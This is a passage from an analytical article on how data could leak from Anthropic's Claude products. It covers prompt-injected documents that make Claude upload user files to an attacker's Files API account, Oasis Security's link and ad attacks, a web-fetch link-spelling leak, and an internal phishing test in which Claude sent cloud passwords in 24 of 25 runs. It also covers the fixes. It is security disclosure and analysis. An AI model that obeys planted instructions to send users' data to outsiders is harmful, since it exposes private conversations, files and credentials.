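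Anthropic's engineers had reached much the same view by May 2026. In *How we contain Claude across products*, they describe an exercise in which an internal researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary instructions from a colleague but included a step that sent the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent the data in 24 of the company's 25 runs of the prompt. The engineers concluded that only limits on the environment, such as network controls, could have stopped this.

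The engineers also advise matching "isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." A developer can often judge a command before Claude runs it, but an office worker usually cannot, so the engineers recommend that administrators set an absolute boundary that is always on. They write that trusting non-experts too much is a failure in its own right.

The article includes a table comparing how much each product relies on its users. Claude Code users "must interpret bash", the language of the command line. The entry for both claude.ai, the web version of the Claude app, and Cowork is "N/A". But that month Anthropic was still telling file creation users to monitor Claude, and Cowork's safety guide gives similar advice. The guide also holds users responsible for scheduled tasks, which run while they are away. Since nobody can watch these tasks live, Anthropic advises people to keep sensitive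 data out of them and review the results afterwards.

The table and the advice are compatible if the table refers only to the sandbox's isolation, which works whether or not anyone is watching. But "N/A" is wrong for the risk that the purchasing manager's notes leak through a permitted network connection, because stopping that leak can depend on the manager.

Under this principle, Anthropic would turn off network access in file creation for people who cannot judge what Claude is doing, and let people who can judge it turn access on. Anthropic's defaults follow the principle for new Enterprise organisations but not for individual users, who have no administrator to set limits for them.

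## How data could still leave through an approved address

Anthropic could protect users who cannot monitor Claude by turning off network access or by making the permitted connections safer. A leak that Johann Rehberger reported on 25 October 2025, four days after the preview ended, is a good test of whether it did enough to secure those connections, because the data left through Anthropic's own servers.

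### What the allowlist failed to check

Rehberger went through the domains that Claude could contact under the default setting, "package managers only", and stopped at the first, api.anthropic.com. Developers' programs use this address to reach Claude and related services, including the Files API, which stores files that developers upload. Each upload includes an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer, and Anthropic stores the file in that customer's account.

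That account did not have to belong to the person using Claude. An attacker could open an Anthropic account, put its key in a document with hidden instructions, and wait for someone to give the document to Claude. In the demonstration on Embrace The Red, a user asks for a summary of such a document. Claude searches past conversations to retrieve the user's latest chat, saves the text as a file in the sandbox, and uploads it to the attacker's account. Rehberger put the limit at 30 MB per upload, many times the size of the purchasing manager's notes on competing bids, and noted that an attacker could take several files.

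The attack worked the first time. Claude then refused it for a while, until Rehberger found a version that succeeded. He did not publish that version.

Claude obeyed a stranger's instructions, a failure that Anthropic had warned could happen. The limit on network traffic should then have kept the data inside the sandbox, but it checked only each request's destination address. Uploads to the manager's own account and to the supplier's account go to the same address, so the allowlist let both through. The attack did not break out of the container or contact any server that Anthropic had not approved.

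A leak like this is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's engineers later noted, about hijacked agents in general, that once an agent has sent the data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### A security flaw or a model safety issue

Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities to companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it considered the flaw a model safety issue, which its policy put out of scope. On 30 October Rehberger updated his post to say that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He attributed the closure to a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him this after he had published the post. SecurityWeek also asked Anthropic whether it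 planned a mitigation, but the article includes no reply.

The label matters because it implies a different fix. An engineer can change a network rule, but if the problem is that Claude obeyed a bad instruction, Anthropic has to train a more resistant model, and it says no model will ever resist everything.

Rehberger argued that the network rule was at fault because the default setting Anthropic had chosen let an attacker take private information. He distinguished safety, which he wrote protects users from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries.

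Rehberger's argument is stronger than Anthropic's first answer, and Anthropic accepted its practical conclusion within five days. The first answer was partly right, because the attack does begin with a failure of the model, and the help article already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties. But a general warning would not lead anyone to suspect a setting called "package managers only". Rehberger pointed out that users might wrongly assume the setting was secure, and installing a package does not require Claude to upload files to an Anthropic account.

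He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Claude might still obey the hidden paragraph in the supplier's proposal, but the sandbox would reject an upload to the supplier's account.

Rehberger told users that until Anthropic made such a change, they could turn the feature off, allow only specific domains or watch Claude closely. Allowing specific domains gives limited protection because those domains add to the approved list rather than replace it, and Anthropic describes no way for a customer to remove an entry from that list. To close this route, a customer had to turn off network access or the whole feature.

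In March 2026, Rehberger reported a different weakness, involving Claude's memory, and Anthropic closed that ticket as a safety issue too. Anthropic encouraged him to send the work to a separate address for model bugs, but he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* that he never got a response. The "safety" label is easier to defend here, since Rehberger himself described this kind of research as AI "social engineering".

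### The same route in Cowork

Less than twelve weeks after Rehberger's first report, the security firm PromptArmor used the Files API to steal files through Cowork, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Cowork can read a folder on the user's computer, and it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the real one. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) notes that Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains to help prevent this kind of theft. Anthropic's API was on that list too.

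In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a file containing hidden instructions, and asks Claude to analyse the folder. Claude sends the attacker's account a loan estimate that includes financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asks the user to approve anything. PromptArmor demonstrated this with Haiku, a smaller Claude model. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent customer records to an attacker by the same route.

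PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it, and that the flaw now extended to Cowork. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and improve how it interacted with the API. The reported plan did not mention the file creation sandbox on claude.ai, where Rehberger had found the flaw.

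Anthropic had therefore launched a second product, Cowork, with a leak that a researcher had already described publicly. It could no longer say the danger was hard to foresee, and Cowork gave Claude access to more of a user's files.

### Two attacks from Oasis Security

In March 2026, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described another attack on claude.ai that used this route. The security firm Oasis Security had built it from three flaws. The first let a link open a new Claude chat with a prompt already typed in, part of which the user could not see. The second let an attacker run a Google ad that showed the genuine claude.com address but sent anyone who clicked it to that link. The third let the attack send data out through the Files API.

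Someone who searched for Claude, clicked the advertisement and sent the innocent-looking prompt could have material from past conversations stolen. The attack didn't need a connector or a document from a stranger. Oasis demonstrated it with a conversation about health.

The allowlist stopped the simplest approach, because the sandbox could not contact an attacker's own server. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) reports that Oasis also considered having Claude send the stolen text to Anthropic's API as an ordinary prompt, charged to the attacker's account. That would not have worked, because Anthropic does not show account owners the prompts sent with their keys. The Files API, however, keeps uploads for the account owner to use later. Both functions are at api.anthropic.com, so an allowlist that checks only the domain cannot block one and allow the other. Luz gave the upload limit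 as 500 MB per file, far above Rehberger's figure, though either limit would be enough for most people's private notes.

When Oasis published its post on 18 March, Anthropic had fixed the hidden prompt flaw and was still working on the other two. Oasis updated the post on 27 May but did not change that description.

The third demonstration after Rehberger's concerned Claude Desktop, the Claude app for computers. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a link that, with one click, opened the app and sent the attacker's prompt. In the March attack, the victim still had to send the prompt. The prompt again told Claude to upload an earlier conversation through the Files API. If the user had also installed Anthropic's Filesystem Server, which lets Claude work with files on the computer, the attacker could then run code there.

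Anthropic fixed the automatic sending before Oasis published its report in July. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) explains that a prompt arriving through such a link now waits for the user to read and send it. Anthropic had also already dealt with the misleading advertisements. But the July report mentions no fix for the Files API and says, in the present tense, that the upload route works on a default installation. Oasis did not date its tests, so this is only weak evidence that the route was still open that month.

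The fixes that Oasis recorded removed ways for an attacker's instructions to reach Claude. They are worth having, but they don't protect the purchasing manager, whose attacker puts the instructions in a supplier's PDF. Anthropic cannot prevent that without stopping Claude from reading documents, but it could close the route by which the data leaves.

### Anthropic's fix for Cowork

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 article on its sandboxes, explains how the company had done so for Cowork. The incident it describes closely resembles PromptArmor's demonstration, although Anthropic attributes it only to a third party. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's key, and Claude uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account.

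Anthropic wrote that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but that it is better understood as a "capability grant". Approving a domain gives the agent every function available there. Anthropic had approved its own API because Cowork cannot work without it, and this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

Cowork now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. When a session starts, the virtual machine receives a token, a temporary credential with limited permissions. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects an upload made with an attacker's key. It also blocks parts of a request that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

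Anthropic's remedy is a stricter form of Rehberger's. Both allow or block a request based on whose credentials it carries, but Rehberger would have limited the sandbox to the user's account, while Anthropic limits Cowork to the current session's credential. Anthropic's version is simpler to enforce, because the proxy only has to recognise one token and does not need to look up who owns a key. It is probably also a little less convenient for some users. If a developer asks Claude to test a program with the developer's own API key, the proxy would presumably reject the request, whereas Rehberger's rule could have allowed it.

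Neither remedy covers the other approved domains. The proxy Anthropic describes inspects traffic to Anthropic's own API, and Rehberger had warned that other sites on the list might allow similar attacks. GitHub, for example, also hosts strangers' accounts. Anthropic's lesson about allowlists applies equally to GitHub, but the article describes no equivalent check there.

To close the Files API leak, Anthropic had to change which requests the sandbox would send, along the lines Rehberger had suggested in October, but it did not need a more resistant model. Its engineers had reason to be careful with a new proxy, because they found that established security software had held up across their products while the parts they wrote themselves, including the allowlist proxy, had failed. That could justify time for testing, but it does not explain why Cowork launched with the upload route open.

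### Whether claude.ai received the same fix

No available source documents an equivalent fix for the file creation sandbox on claude.ai. Anthropic describes the session token check only for Cowork and does not say when it added the check. The check came after PromptArmor's demonstration in January 2026, if that was the incident Anthropic described, and before the article in May. InfoQ's July summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, also attributes the change only to Cowork.

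The November 2026 version of the help article still lists api.anthropic.com among the domains that the file creation sandbox can contact, and does not mention a check on accounts or keys. The listing does not prove that the leak remains, because Cowork still contacts the same address and is safe from this attack. Anthropic may have added a similar check to claude.ai without announcing it, as companies often do with security fixes.

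But customers cannot learn from the documentation whether the most thoroughly documented leak under "package managers only" still works, even though that setting is described as balancing functionality with security. The article also doesn't explain why the file creation sandbox needs Anthropic's API. If the sandbox doesn't need it for anything important, Anthropic could take the address off the list. If it does, Anthropic is well placed to check credentials at the proxy that filters the container's traffic, since it runs both.

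### Web fetch and the phishing test

Data could also leave through web fetch, which the egress settings do not cover. *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's advice to developers in September 2025 to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information. In the Claude app, Anthropic relied on the rule that an address had to come from the user or a search.

On 15 July, Willison (2026) reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Ayush Paul had found an exception. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose links represented letters of the alphabet, so that Claude spelled out private information by choosing which ones to open. He read a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of visits.

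Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping web fetch from following links on fetched pages. This made Claude slightly less useful, since it can no longer use the tool to move through a site on its own. Like the Cowork proxy, the fix works even when an injection succeeds.

Anthropic's internal phishing test also supports such limits. Claude Code sent an employee's cloud passwords to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, and the instruction came from the person Claude was supposed to obey. Anthropic's engineers explained that their model-level defences rely on what the user intends, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. They thought a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Besides network controls, they pointed to limits on which files Claude can read, which would have prevented it from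 reading the passwords.

The 24 successes show that Claude may carry out a prompt almost every time once it looks legitimate, but they came from repeating one prompt, so they do not mean that 96% of such attacks would work. The test used an outside address that an ordinary allowlist could have blocked. If Claude had instead uploaded the passwords to a stranger's Anthropic account, an allowlist that approved api.anthropic.com without checking the API key would have let them through.
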